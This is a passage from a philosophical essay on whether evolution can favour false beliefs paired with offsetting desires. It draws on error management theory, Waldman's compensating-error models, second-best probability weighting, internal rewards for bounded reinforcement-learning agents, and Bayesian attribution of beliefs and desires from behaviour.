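Emil's desires are hard to imagine in real life, but animals weigh probabilities against stakes whenever they hear a noise. Lemos describes a species of bird that takes every sound except birdsong as a sign of danger and flies away. Most of these sounds are harmless, so most of the birds' beliefs about danger are false. The birds can still do well if they get enough quiet to eat and mate. Lemos offers this example as a reply Plantinga could make, because an unreliable faculty seems to serve these birds well even without odd desires.

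His answer is that a mutant that could better tell dangerous sounds from harmless ones would do better still, because it would keep feeding while its competitors fled from falling twigs, and so would leave more offspring. That is plausible if such a mutant arises and its better hearing doesn't have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. But Lemos has stipulated what the birds believe, and nobody could tell this by watching them. A bird that knew most rustles were harmless would also flee from every one if it cared enough about avoiding the rare hawk.

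### How likely must a hawk be?

A bird that hears a rustle can make two mistakes. It can flee from nothing (a false positive) or stay when there is a hawk (a false negative). Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, point out that a decision maker with uncertain evidence can make one of these errors less often only by making the other more often. Their error management theory predicts that evolved judgment will lean toward the less harmful error if the evidence is uncertain, the problem repeatedly affected fitness over evolutionary history, and the two errors harmed fitness unequally. They compare this to a smoke alarm, whose manufacturers accept many false alarms because missing a real fire is much worse.

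How far the bird should lean follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of a hawk, M the cost of staying when there is one, and F the cost of fleeing when there isn't. Fleeing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and staying has an expected cost of pM, so the bird should flee when pM > (1 − p)F. If z = M/F is the ratio of the two costs, this becomes

p > 1/(1 + z).

When a missed hawk and a false alarm are equally bad, the animal should react once the chance of a hawk exceeds 50 percent. This threshold drops to 33 percent if missing a hawk is twice as bad as a false alarm, and to 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Most of the drop comes early, so even a modest difference in how bad the errors are can make an animal look very nervous.

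Now compare two birds that hear the same rustle.

| | Believed chance of a hawk | Ratio of costs (z) | Threshold for fleeing | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful bird | 0.15 | 9 | 0.10 | Flees |
| Alarmist bird | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | Flees |

Suppose that 0.15 is the correct probability and that missing a hawk is nine times as bad for the bird's fitness. The alarmist bird then has a compensating pair, because it overrates the danger and underrates the harm of being caught. Observing how the birds respond to other noises would hardly help to tell them apart. The alarmist's odds on a hawk are 8.5 times the careful bird's. If it inflates the odds by that factor for every noise, the two respond differently only when the true risk of a hawk is between 10 and 10.5 percent. A factor of exactly 9 would remove that difference, by the same exchange that let Emil match Dora.

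### Biased behavior and biased belief

In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that advocates of the theory often fail to say which of these birds they have in mind. McKay and Efferson distinguish behavioral bias from cognitive bias. An animal has a behavioral bias if it makes one kind of error more often than the other, which an observer can establish from a record of what it did and what was there. It has a cognitive bias if its beliefs differ systematically from those of a Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule) with the same evidence. Both birds have a behavioral bias, but only the alarmist has a cognitive one.

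Their example is a man in a bar who minds missing an opportunity so much more than being turned down that he will approach any woman who he thinks has at least a 1 percent chance of being interested. If he correctly believes that the chance is 2 percent, he approaches every woman he meets, and 98 percent of them reject him. He looks wildly overconfident, but his belief about his chances is accurate.

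*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), a longer statement of the theory, shows the confusion clearly. According to McKay and Efferson, the paper first separates mistaken beliefs from mistaken acts, but then defines adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the careful bird adopts the belief that a hawk is near whenever it flees, even though it thinks there is an 85 percent chance that no hawk is there. If a biased belief is nothing more than this, the theory's main prediction already follows from expected utility theory. McKay and Efferson think the theory can also support a more novel claim, that selection sometimes favors distorted beliefs because of the behavior they lead to.

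They then show how little the behavior reveals, using a model with three mental quantities. Suppose that in the open a hawk's attack is z times as costly as a false alarm, but that near thick cover the attack usually fails and costs no more than a false alarm. A bird may be unsure which kind of place it is in. Its caution now depends on

- p, how likely it thinks a hawk is,
- q, how likely it thinks it is that the costs are unequal,
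- z, how unequal it thinks they are if so.

For a bird that always takes the better option, the model reduces to a simple rule, which is to flee when

p × [2 + q(z − 1)] > 1.

The threshold is 1/(1 + z), as before, when q is 1, and one half when q is 0. Raising any of the three quantities makes the bird more cautious, provided the others aren't zero and z is above 1. So do infinitely many combinations of changes, including some in which one or two of the quantities fall and the others rise enough to outweigh the fall. The rule gives the same result for every bird in this table.

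| Chance of a hawk (p) | Chance that costs are unequal (q) | Ratio if unequal (z) | p × [2 + q(z − 1)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | any | 1.5 |

McKay and Efferson's animals do not always take the better option, but they take it more reliably the more there is to gain. Four equally erratic birds with the same result would still flee equally often. An evolutionary argument that caution benefited the birds' ancestors therefore predicts the fleeing, but not which row of the table describes the birds.

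### Would selection distort the belief?

Exaggerating the danger helps the alarmist bird only because the bird also undervalues its life. If it valued its life correctly but still exaggerated the danger, it would flee from any noise with a hawk risk above about 1.3 percent, when the best threshold is 10 percent. McKay and Efferson illustrate the general point with approaching sounds, which people tend to hear as arriving sooner than they do. Error management theorists explain this by the danger of being caught unprepared. But someone who judged the arrival time correctly and got ready early would be just as safe, and would also know when the source of the sound would arrive. Distorted beliefs can be better than accurate beliefs combined with early preparation only if something prevents accurate beliefs, such as the extra brain tissue they would need. McKay and Efferson say that earlier accounts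 of the theory left this assumption out.

In reply, *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), which Haselton co-wrote, gives reasons why selection might have distorted beliefs anyway. A distorted belief might take fewer resources to produce or be quicker to act on. It might have been easier to evolve from what the brain already had. Or selection might have reached it through small improvements, while every path to a better design passed through worse ones. The paper also cites psychologists' evidence that people are poor Bayesians, which supports the assumption that accurate beliefs are hard to achieve.

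The first two reasons don't favor the alarmist bird over the careful one, since "leave when in doubt" is also fast and takes little processing. The other two might, but they depend on which variants arose among the ancestors, as Plantinga's argument about Paul did. Johnson and colleagues also cite a model by Bouskila and Blumstein in which animals that overestimate the risk of predation die less often than those that estimate it correctly. Animals that estimate the risk correctly but have a lower threshold for fleeing could reduce their mortality in the same way.

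McKay and Dennett asked in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), a year before McKay's paper with Efferson, whether any false beliefs are adaptive in themselves. They set aside lucky accidents, such as a man missing a plane that crashes because he thought it left an hour later. They also set aside what they call cautious action policies. For example, people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it is empty. This shows only that they believe a car *might* be coming, which isn't false just because the road is empty. McKay and Dennett think much of the evidence for error management, including caution about food and suspicion of strangers, may have the same explanation.

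They argue that even where a belief-forming system leans toward false alarms, each false alarm is still a disadvantage, which selection tolerates. People would prefer a smoke alarm that caught every fire and never went off for toast, and Lemos's discriminating mutant is the biological equivalent of that alarm.

Positive illusions are the only candidates that pass McKay and Dennett's test. These are flattering beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves. Most people rate themselves, their partners and their children as better than average. In studies, people with HIV or AIDS who had unrealistically hopeful views of their illness declined more slowly and lived longer. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs may protect health by reducing the body's response to stress, and that flattering beliefs about their children may keep parents devoted to them.

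The health evidence is correlational, and a slowly progressing illness could itself make a patient hopeful. But if the belief does help the patient, it does so without leading to any action, unlike the birds' beliefs, so no change in desires could replace it. Positive illusions that work by making people try harder are more like the alarmist bird's fear. An athlete who trains hard may overrate her chance of a medal, or she may judge it correctly and want the medal very much.

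### Experiments on belief and choice

One way to learn what people believe is to make both errors equally bad. McKay and Dennett note that someone who had to bet her life on whether a car was coming would probably bet that it wasn't, even though she looks before crossing. Wilke and Barrett used much lower stakes in a 2009 experiment that McKay and Efferson discuss. Participants foraged for fruit and other resources on a computer, and after each hit or miss they predicted whether the next attempt would succeed. Every correct prediction earned the same amount. Participants had no other reason to care whether there was fruit on a screen, so the experiment largely avoids the problem with Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation. A prediction of "hit" should therefore mean that the participant thought a hit at least as likely as a miss.

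The sequences were equivalent to coin tosses, but participants expected streaks, and they did not improve with practice. This may not show a cognitive bias because, as McKay and Efferson point out, no strategy predicts a fair coin better than any other. A participant who knew that the sequence was random could have predicted streaks without doing any worse. McKay and Efferson propose telling people in advance that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, only 48 of the remaining 98 events are hits, so anyone who still predicts a streak loses money.

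Other researchers have asked for judgments instead of choices. In a 1982 study by Abbey, hidden observers watched a man and a woman who had just met talk to each other, then rated how sexually interested each was. Male observers saw more interest in the women than female observers did. The observers weren't deciding whether to approach anyone, so a wish to avoid missing an opportunity does not explain the difference. McKay and Efferson take this as better evidence of a cognitive bias, but note that the men and women may have had different past experiences that justified different expectations. The comparison also doesn't show which sex was wrong.

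Ideally, an experiment would record beliefs and choices separately while the stakes changed. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, did this for two-player games by varying the payoffs, asking players for their beliefs about their opponents, and recording the players' own choices. This let them study how actions depend on beliefs and how beliefs depend on opponents' behavior. Their games were not about danger, but the same design would separate a careful person, whose stated probability of danger would match the evidence, from an alarmist, whose stated probability would be too high.

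Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, kept the evidence the same and varied the cost of errors. A die roll made the hidden state red with probability one third and blue otherwise. Each subject saw a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time and then guessed the color. With equal stakes, a correct guess gained 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. With unequal stakes, both amounts doubled if the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue (z = 2).

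Among the experiment's 670 subjects, the share of guesses that were red rose from 16.9 percent with equal stakes to 58.8 percent with unequal ones. The threshold formula predicts an increase of about this size. By Bayes' rule, the probability of red is 43 percent after a red signal and 25 percent after a blue one. A subject who went by her own signal and maximized her expected winnings would therefore never guess red when the threshold was 50 percent. When the threshold was 33 percent, she would guess red after every red signal, which is about 47 percent of the time. Subjects guessed red more often than predicted in both conditions.

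The experimenters did not ask subjects what they believed, so higher stakes may have made red seem more likely to them. That would be surprising, because the subjects knew how the die determined the color and could hear the monitor roll it. The careful bird's explanation is enough to account for the result.

Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a cognitive bias directly. Some psychologists think people evolved to suspect hidden agents behind events, because overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one. In some sessions, the instructions described payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments that "we" would hand out, but described payoffs in the blue state only as rising or falling. The wording had no detectable effect on guesses. Perhaps no such bias exists, or the wording was too mild to provoke it.

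Their article also contains a model of the "evolution" of beliefs, by which they mean change along a chain of people who learn from private signals and from one another's choices, not natural selection. Suppose there is no danger, and each person thinks her signals are right with probability r. In fact, she perceives an all-clear less often than that, with probability r − α, so α measures her bias toward alarm. Her belief in danger will rise on average if

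belief < α/(2r − 1),

because alarms then come more often than she expects. If r is 0.6, a bias of 0.2 is enough to push any belief upward. If r is 0.9, a bias of 0.1 raises only beliefs below one in eight, and stronger fears tend to shrink toward the truth. (The article treats 0.1 as the largest possible bias in the second case, but its own definition allows up to 0.9, so reliable signals offer less protection than it suggests.)

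In the simulations, people's choices matched their beliefs about danger when the two errors were equally harmful. When one error was more harmful than the other, most people in a chain could choose the cautious option while correctly believing that danger was unlikely. Someone who saw only their choices would think they were exaggerating the danger.

### A simple belief or one that is never false

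The careful and alarmist birds disagree about how likely a hawk is. But the birds Lemos describes may have no belief about hawks in particular. They might believe only that there is "a hawk or a twig or the wind", with a list long enough to cover everything that makes them flee. Such a belief is never false, and a bird that disliked everything on the list would behave the same way.

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, consider this kind of choice for a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at BB pellets. If a pellet goes by and the frog believes "fly", it is wrong. If it believes "fly or pellet", it is right. They first show that selection can favor a frog that makes mistakes. One frog has the single belief "fly or pellet", is never wrong, and eats whatever it sees. Another has separate beliefs for flies and pellets, sometimes confuses them, and eats only what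 it takes for a fly. The second frog does better when

c × P(pellet) × (1 − e₂) > b × P(fly) × e₁,

where c is the harm from eating a pellet, b is the benefit of eating a fly, e₁ is the chance of taking a fly for a pellet and e₂ is the chance of taking a pellet for a fly. The left side is the harm it avoids and the right side is the food it misses. In one of their examples, pellets are five times as common as flies and do 40 times as much harm as a fly does good. The second frog then wins even if it misidentifies 99 percent of both, because the first frog eats every pellet.

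To decide which belief a particular frog has, they turn to the Akaike information criterion, a formula that statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new data. A model's score is

log(probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters.

The second term penalizes complexity. A curve with 15 parameters can pass exactly through 15 data points, but it will probably predict the next point badly because it has fitted the noise in the first 15. A straight line that misses most of the points slightly can score better.

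Roche and Sober apply this to beliefs by assuming that a brain state is about whatever makes it more likely to occur. Researchers can record how often the state occurs around flies, pellets, both and neither. On the "fly" model, only flies raise its frequency, while on the "fly or pellet" model, either one raises it by the same amount. If the state is common around flies and much rarer around pellets alone, the "fly" model scores higher, and any occurrences in the pellet-only case count as mistakes. It is then better to attribute some false beliefs to the frog than only true ones. This conflicts with a simple version of the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, on which interpreters should interpret a creature so that as many of its beliefs as possible are true.

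But simplicity does not decide between these two models, because each has one adjustable parameter and so receives the same penalty. The model that fits the data better scores higher. If the frog reacts to flies and pellets alike, that model is "fly or pellet", however contrived it sounds. The penalty matters when the alternative is a model on which the state is about ten patterns on the frog's own retina, each with its own parameter. In Roche and Sober's example, the data have a probability of 0.9 under the retinal model and only 0.1 under the "fly" model, yet the "fly" model scores higher, at −3.3 against −10.1. If all ten patterns had the same effect, one parameter would cover them, and the retinal model would score higher, at −1.1.

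Lemos's birds react to twigs and hawks alike, so by Roche and Sober's method their alarm is about any noise other than birdsong. The alarm would then never be false, and there would be none of the false positives that worried Lemos. But this conclusion depends on identifying a belief only by its causes. The alarm also makes the bird fly away, which is a reason to think that it is about danger. Roche and Sober do not present their assumption as an adequate theory of what beliefs mean, and they estimate which attribution will predict best, which may not be the true one. Their method also would not distinguish the careful bird from the alarmist, since the same noises alarm them both.

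## Errors in belief that offset errors in desire

A bird that judged both the danger and the value of its own life correctly would do at least as well as the alarmist bird, and better wherever only one of the two mattered. Yet in some economists' models, selection does not replace agents whose errors offset each other, or replaces them very slowly. Computer scientists have found that an artificial agent with a poor grasp of its surroundings can do better with altered desires than with the ones its designer intended.

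### The lazy, overconfident forager

The economist Waldman (1994) argued in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* that natural selection can preserve systematic errors in a sexually reproducing species. Dobbs and Molho (1999) describe his example in *Evolution and Sub-Optimal Behaviour*. People inherit one trait that affects how they estimate their own ability and another that affects how much they dislike effort. Someone who overrates her ability works too hard because she expects too much from each hour of work, while someone who is lazy works too little. A person with both faults may work about the right amount.

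Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that a woman who forages for h hours a day raises h/2 − h²/32 children, where the first term is the benefit of the food and the second is the harm from the work. She raises the most children if she forages for eight hours a day. An overconfident forager believes that she finds 50 percent more food per hour than she does. A lazy forager dislikes the work twice as much as its effect on her fitness warrants. Each works the number of hours that seems best to her.

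| Forager | Hours a day | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and industrious | 8 | 2 |
| Overconfident and lazy | 6 | 1.875 |
| Accurate and lazy | 4 | 1.5 |
| Overconfident and industrious | 12 | 1.5 |

The forager's overconfidence offsets her laziness. Waldman calls such a combination a second-best adaptation: some other combination of traits would be fitter, but changing any single trait reduces fitness. If she learned her true ability but stayed lazy, she would work four hours a day and raise fewer children.

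### One parent or two

Whether the pair of errors can last depends on how children inherit it. Suppose one person in a thousand is an accurate, industrious mutant and everyone else is overconfident and lazy. If children copied a single parent, the mutants' descendants would multiply almost 7 percent faster than everyone else in each generation and would be in the majority after about 107 generations.

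With two parents, a rare mutant almost always has a partner who is overconfident and lazy. Each child takes each trait from either parent with equal probability, so only a quarter of the children are accurate and industrious. Half have just one of the two faults, and those are the children who do worst. In Dobbs and Molho's version of the model, the mother's traits determine the number of children, so mutant women have 2 children and the partners of mutant men have 1.875. From one generation to the next, the mutants' share of the population is multiplied by

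¼ × (2 + 1.875) / 1.875 ≈ 0.52.

The best type therefore loses almost half its share of the population every generation, even though its members have the most children. People with one fault lose about a tenth of their share, so the population returns to being overconfident and lazy.

If F is the fertility of the best type and S that of the second-best, then by the same calculation the best type dies out whenever S is greater than F/3, provided that people with only one of the faults do worse than people with both. A mutant could therefore have nearly three times as many children as everyone else and still fail. A large enough group of accurate, industrious immigrants could take over, because they would often have children with one another. In this example, mutants could also take over if at least about 88 percent of them sought each other out.

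Dobbs and Molho find that additional traits usually strengthen the protection. If the best type differs in three traits, only one child in eight inherits all of them, and the best type needs more than seven times the fertility to overcome this dilution. One of their examples has eight types that differ in ability, patience and dislike of effort. A type with low ability, high patience and a strong dislike of effort is only the third most fertile, but it can resist all the others if people pair off at random.

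In *Mentors and Recombinators*, Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to people who learn their habits from others. With probability r, a newcomer learns each trait from a different mentor instead of copying one person. An outside type then fails to spread if its payoff multiplied by 1 − r is below that of the established type, as long as its traits also do badly when mixed with the established type's traits. If half of all newcomers learn from different mentors, a type with almost twice the established type's payoff can fail to spread.

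These results explain how a compensating pair could persist, but not how it could start. In a population of accurate, industrious foragers, the rare person with both faults would have the same trouble passing them on together. *Mating system and speciation I*, a study in population genetics, similarly finds that recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes, strongly impedes the spread of pairs of mutations that are harmful unless they occur together. *Game changing mutation* describes a model of sexual reproduction in which a single new mutation may be enough to move a population from one good combination to a better one, although biologists have usually thought that at least two are necessary.

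A compensating pair arises most easily when one fault becomes common while it is still useful. Perhaps food was once so scarce that resting was better than foraging, and laziness spread. When food became plentiful, a lazy forager who was also overconfident would have raised 1.875 children, compared with her neighbors' 1.5. Overconfidence could then have spread without any other trait having to change at the same time.

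### Biases that come in small steps

Waldman's argument depends on traits differing by large steps. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, consider biases that can vary slightly in strength, using barter as their example. A trader usually offers goods that he does not value highly, and a partner who overlooks this expects too much from an exchange and trades too often. Someone who overvalues whatever he already owns trades too seldom. A trader whose two biases match in strength, however strong they are, makes the same trades as a trader with no bias. Frenkel and colleagues treat the overvaluing as a misperception, but a fondness for one's own things would affect trade in the same way.

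They then suppose that people spend a small fraction p of their time on other activities, in which the biases do not cancel. In the foraging example, an overconfident woman might also try to jump ravines that are too wide for her. Slightly reducing her overconfidence would help her with ravines in proportion to the size of the reduction, but the resulting mismatch with her laziness would reduce her foraging success only in proportion to the square of that size. A small enough reduction therefore benefits her overall, as does a matching reduction in laziness afterward.

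Under these conditions the only second-best adaptation is to have no biases. But the population gets there very slowly, perhaps over a great many generations. Frenkel and colleagues show that it first moves quickly to some matching pair of biases, then drifts through a series of slightly weaker pairs, and that the number of steps grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Meanwhile a mutant with no biases cannot take over, since its children with biased partners inherit mismatched traits. Like Cleo's garden, the other activities expose an error that the first activity hid, so selection can act on it.

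### Distorted odds

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of risky choice, includes two distortions that might offset each other. People value gains and losses on an S-shaped curve, so each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. They also choose as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. In *Second-best probability weighting*, Herold and Netzer (2023) take the S-shaped curve as given and ask which way of perceiving probabilities would then lead to choices that maximize evolutionary fitness.

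Their agent accepts or refuses gambles that have one possible gain and one possible loss, both measured in fitness. Suppose that a gain of x feels as good as √x and a loss of y feels as bad as √y. The agent meets a gamble with a 0.2 chance of gaining 8 and a 0.8 chance of losing 1. Its expected effect on fitness is

0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.8,

so the agent should accept. If it perceives the chances correctly, the gamble feels like

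0.2 × √8 − 0.8 × √1 ≈ −0.23,

and it refuses. If it thinks the chance of winning is one third, the gamble feels like

⅓ × √8 − ⅔ × √1 ≈ +0.28,

and it accepts.

The figure of one third comes from a general rule, which is that the perceived odds should be the square root of the true odds. Here the true odds of winning are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root is 0.5, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. To see why the rule works, let q be the true odds. A gamble raises expected fitness when

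q × x > y,

and the agent accepts it when

√q × √x > √y.

Squaring both sides of the second condition gives the first, so the agent makes the right choice about every gamble of this kind, whatever the stakes or odds. Yet it misjudges every probability except 0, 50 and 100 percent. For example, it takes a 1 percent chance to be about 9 percent and a 99 percent chance to be about 91 percent.

If losses also feel worse than equal gains feel good, the agent needs to be more optimistic. Suppose a loss feels 1.5 times as bad as a gain of the same size feels good. The perceived odds of winning must then be 1.5 times the square root of the true odds, so the agent should think it has a 60 percent chance of winning a fair coin toss.

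Herold and Netzer prove that for any S-shaped curve that treats gains and losses alike, the best perception exaggerates small chances and plays down large ones. This can fully offset the distortion in values only if value is proportional to some fixed power of the gain or loss, such as the square root. Suppose instead that the agent values a gain of x at the logarithm of 1 + x, and likewise for losses. A 1 in 5 chance of gaining 4, with a loss of 1 otherwise, exactly breaks even. To see it as breaking even, the agent must perceive the odds of winning as about 0.43 to 1. If both stakes are ten times as large, it must perceive them as about 0.65 to 1, so no single distortion of the chances is right for both gambles.

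Even the square-root agent can misjudge more complex gambles. Equal chances of gaining 1 and 9 average out to a gain of 5, but their square roots average 2, while the square root of 5 is about 2.24. An agent that weighed the chances correctly would therefore value this gamble less than a certain gain of 5. Herold and Netzer searched by computer for the best distortion when each gamble had two possible gains and two possible losses. With square-root values, the best one they found achieved an expected fitness of 0.2707, out of a maximum of 0.2714. With tenth-root values, which curve much more sharply, the best one achieved 0.2672. They searched only one standard form of distortion, but the best distortions came within 2 percent of the maximum in every case they tried.

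Correcting only one error in such a pair can do harm. If the square-root agent learned the true chances but kept its values, it would refuse the gamble it ought to accept. Herold and Netzer raise this objection to proposals to improve people's decisions by giving them a more accurate sense of small probabilities.

They also predict that people whose values are more sharply curved will distort probabilities more. The evidence is weak so far. In published estimates for 45 countries, they found a correlation of about 0.23 between probability distortion and the curvature of values for gains, and only 0.02 for losses. An earlier version of the paper, *Second-best Probability Weighting* (Herold and Netzer, 2015), also reports correlations close to zero in two experiments, but these had only 10 and 16 participants.

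It is also unclear whether the distortion is an error of belief. Researchers estimate it from people's choices, and the weights people appear to give to winning and losing need not add up to one, whereas probabilities must. A lottery player may know that her chance is one in a million and still give it more weight than that when she decides, in which case the distortion would be in how she chooses rather than in what she believes. Herold and Netzer describe the distortion as a misperception, but their result about fitness holds whether or not it is one.

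Their model does not explain why the values are curved. They suggest that a way of valuing payoffs may have evolved first, for simple choices with certain results, and that the ability to handle explicit probabilities evolved later and had to fit with it. In the 2015 version they also find that if distorted probabilities came first, S-shaped values would be the best response. They report a later model by Netzer and colleagues (2021) in which neither has to come first, because limits on what the agent can perceive make it best to have S-shaped values and to give extra attention to rare events.

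### A bird that cannot plan far ahead

In these models the desire is already in error and the belief adjusts to it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, consider the reverse case, in which the desire adjusts to the belief. They study artificial agents that choose actions using a reward function and a world model. A reward function defines numerically what an agent pursues, and is the formal counterpart of desire. A world model predicts what the agent's actions will lead to, and is the counterpart of belief. Designers usually give an agent a reward function that expresses their own goal. Sorg and colleagues asked whether an agent with limited abilities would serve that goal better if it pursued something else.

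In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. But the bird can plan only a limited number of moves ahead, and if the worm is farther away than that, every move looks equally good and the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, then searched for the best balance between novelty and food. The bird now explored systematically until the worm was within its planning range. In some cases the added reward helped as much as planning at least two more moves ahead. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan the eight moves needed to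 reach any worm.

The second experiment comes closer to a false belief. The bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it sees a worm only when standing on it, and its world model cannot represent which corridors it has already checked. In two further experiments, the model is wrong about one part of the grid. One grid has a dark room with two locations that the bird cannot tell apart. The other has a fan that blows the bird away from the worm, but the model treats the bird's movements as independent of where the worm is. For these grids, the altered reward gives the bird a strong aversion to places where its predictions often fail and a slight preference for actions it has seldom tried.

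| Worms eaten per 100,000 moves | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best altered reward | Strong comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 600 | 1 | 7,450 | 11,530 |
| Dark room | 440 | 1,380 | 8,950 | 9,030 |
| Fan | 180 | 3,350 | 8,060 | 8,260 |

A bird that cared only about worms almost never found a hidden one. Presumably it kept returning to where it had last eaten, the one place the next worm could not be. The most successful bird cared nearly seven times as much about novelty as about eating. In the dark-room grid, the bird with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model wrongly predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The bird with the altered reward took the longer route around the room.

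The reward that Sorg and colleagues tuned for the dark room also worked well with the fan, where the bird ate 7,820 worms. Paul's desires, by contrast, needed a new adjustment for each situation. Law held that no set of desires could make up for an unreliable faculty. The bird is a partial exception, since its aversion protects it from more than one kind of mistake. But it can dislike places where its predictions fail only because it keeps an accurate record of those failures. Its model is also right about most of the grid, including the way around.

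Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from its designer's. A follow-up by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compares altered rewards with the usual remedy for short-sighted planning, in which the agent estimates how promising its position will be where its plan stops. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as the designer and ask which rewards would lead to reproductive success across a range of environments. On this view, curiosity may be a desire that makes up for what an animal cannot see or work out.

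### How much this helps Paul

Herold and Netzer's square-root agent is wrong about almost every probability, so its faculty for judging chances is unreliable by Plantinga's standard. Yet it chooses correctly in an unlimited number of situations with one simple set of desires. The four odd Pauls do not give Plantinga an example of this kind.

An agent that perceives the square root of the true odds makes orderly errors. It never takes the less likely of two events for the more likely, and anyone who knew the rule could recover the true odds by squaring the perceived ones, so it keeps all the information about chances that an accurate agent would have. The overconfident forager likewise knows where the food is and that longer hours bring more of it. Neither error resembles mistaking a tiger for a pussycat or believing that the way to pet an animal is to run away from it. These models make it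 plausible that selection has left people with beliefs that are skewed in degree, but they don't support the idea that it would leave them with beliefs that are mostly about things that aren't there.

Waldman's argument applies to one of the Pauls, the one who wants to be eaten by a tiger but believes that any given tiger is unlikely to eat him. Suppose that hominids inherited this desire and this belief separately. In a tribe where everyone had both, a rare ordinary hominid with neither would find a partner from the tribe, and half of their children would inherit only one of the two, which is fatal. The ordinary type would need more than three times the tribe's fertility to spread, so the tribe's combination could persist even though ordinary hominids cope better with sleeping tigers.

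By the same arithmetic, they could never spread among ordinary hominids, because their share of the population would fall by more than half in each generation. They also could not evolve one fault at a time, as the overconfident, lazy foragers may have.

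## Recovering beliefs and rewards from recorded choices

Because Waldman invented his foragers, he could say that they were lazy and overconfident. Someone who only watched them leave camp in the morning would have to infer what they believed and wanted from the hours they kept. People make such inferences all the time, and psychologists have modeled how. Computer scientists have tried to build machines that learn what someone wants by watching them. So far, every method relies on some assumption about the person that the behavior cannot confirm.

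### What the student wanted for lunch

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

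Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They thus attributed to him a false belief and a desire for a truck that never appears on the screen.

Sixteen people watched 73 such scenarios, which differed in the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. After each one they rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues then tried to reproduce these ratings with a model that applies Bayes' rule to combinations of beliefs, desires and percepts (what the student sees). In words, the rule is

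P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation, given the action) ∝
P(action, given new beliefs and desires)
× P(new beliefs, given percepts and old beliefs)
× P(percepts, given the situation)
× P(old beliefs, desires and situation),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right assumes that the student plans sensibly. He weighs the food against a small cost for each step and usually, though not always, takes the best step. The next assumes that he revises his beliefs rationally, and the one after it that he notices whatever is in his line of sight. The last factor is the observer's starting opinion, which the model spreads almost evenly over the possibilities.

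The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. Three simpler models each did worse on desires, beliefs, or both.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
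| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that allows no false beliefs can't predict what beliefs viewers will attribute to the student, and it is also worse at predicting what desires they will attribute to him. It is hard to explain why he walked past the Korean truck unless he expected to find a Mexican one.

These correlations measure how well the model matches the viewers' judgments, not how accurately either describes the student. Baker and colleagues point out that people may assume others act rationally even where they don't. Of the 78 scenarios they produced, they also left out five that no rational student would have acted out. A student with beliefs like those of Plantinga's cat lover, who wanted Lebanese food and thought he could get it by walking away from the truck, would take the same path as the student in the animation. The model assigns this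 possibility zero probability because it assumes that the student knows where his steps will take him.

Even a sensible student leaves some doubt about how much he wanted the Mexican truck and how confident he was of finding it. Let p be the chance he gives to its being there, d the extra enjoyment it would bring him over the Korean truck, and c the cost of going to look. Roughly, he goes if

p × d > c.

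When c is 3, he will go if he is fairly confident and mildly keen (p × d = 0.8 × 5 = 4) or doubtful but very keen (0.2 × 20 = 4). His return to the Korean truck shows that he prefers it to the Lebanese one, but it doesn't help to separate p from d. An observer who settles on one combination of p and d is relying on her starting opinion about which combinations are more likely.

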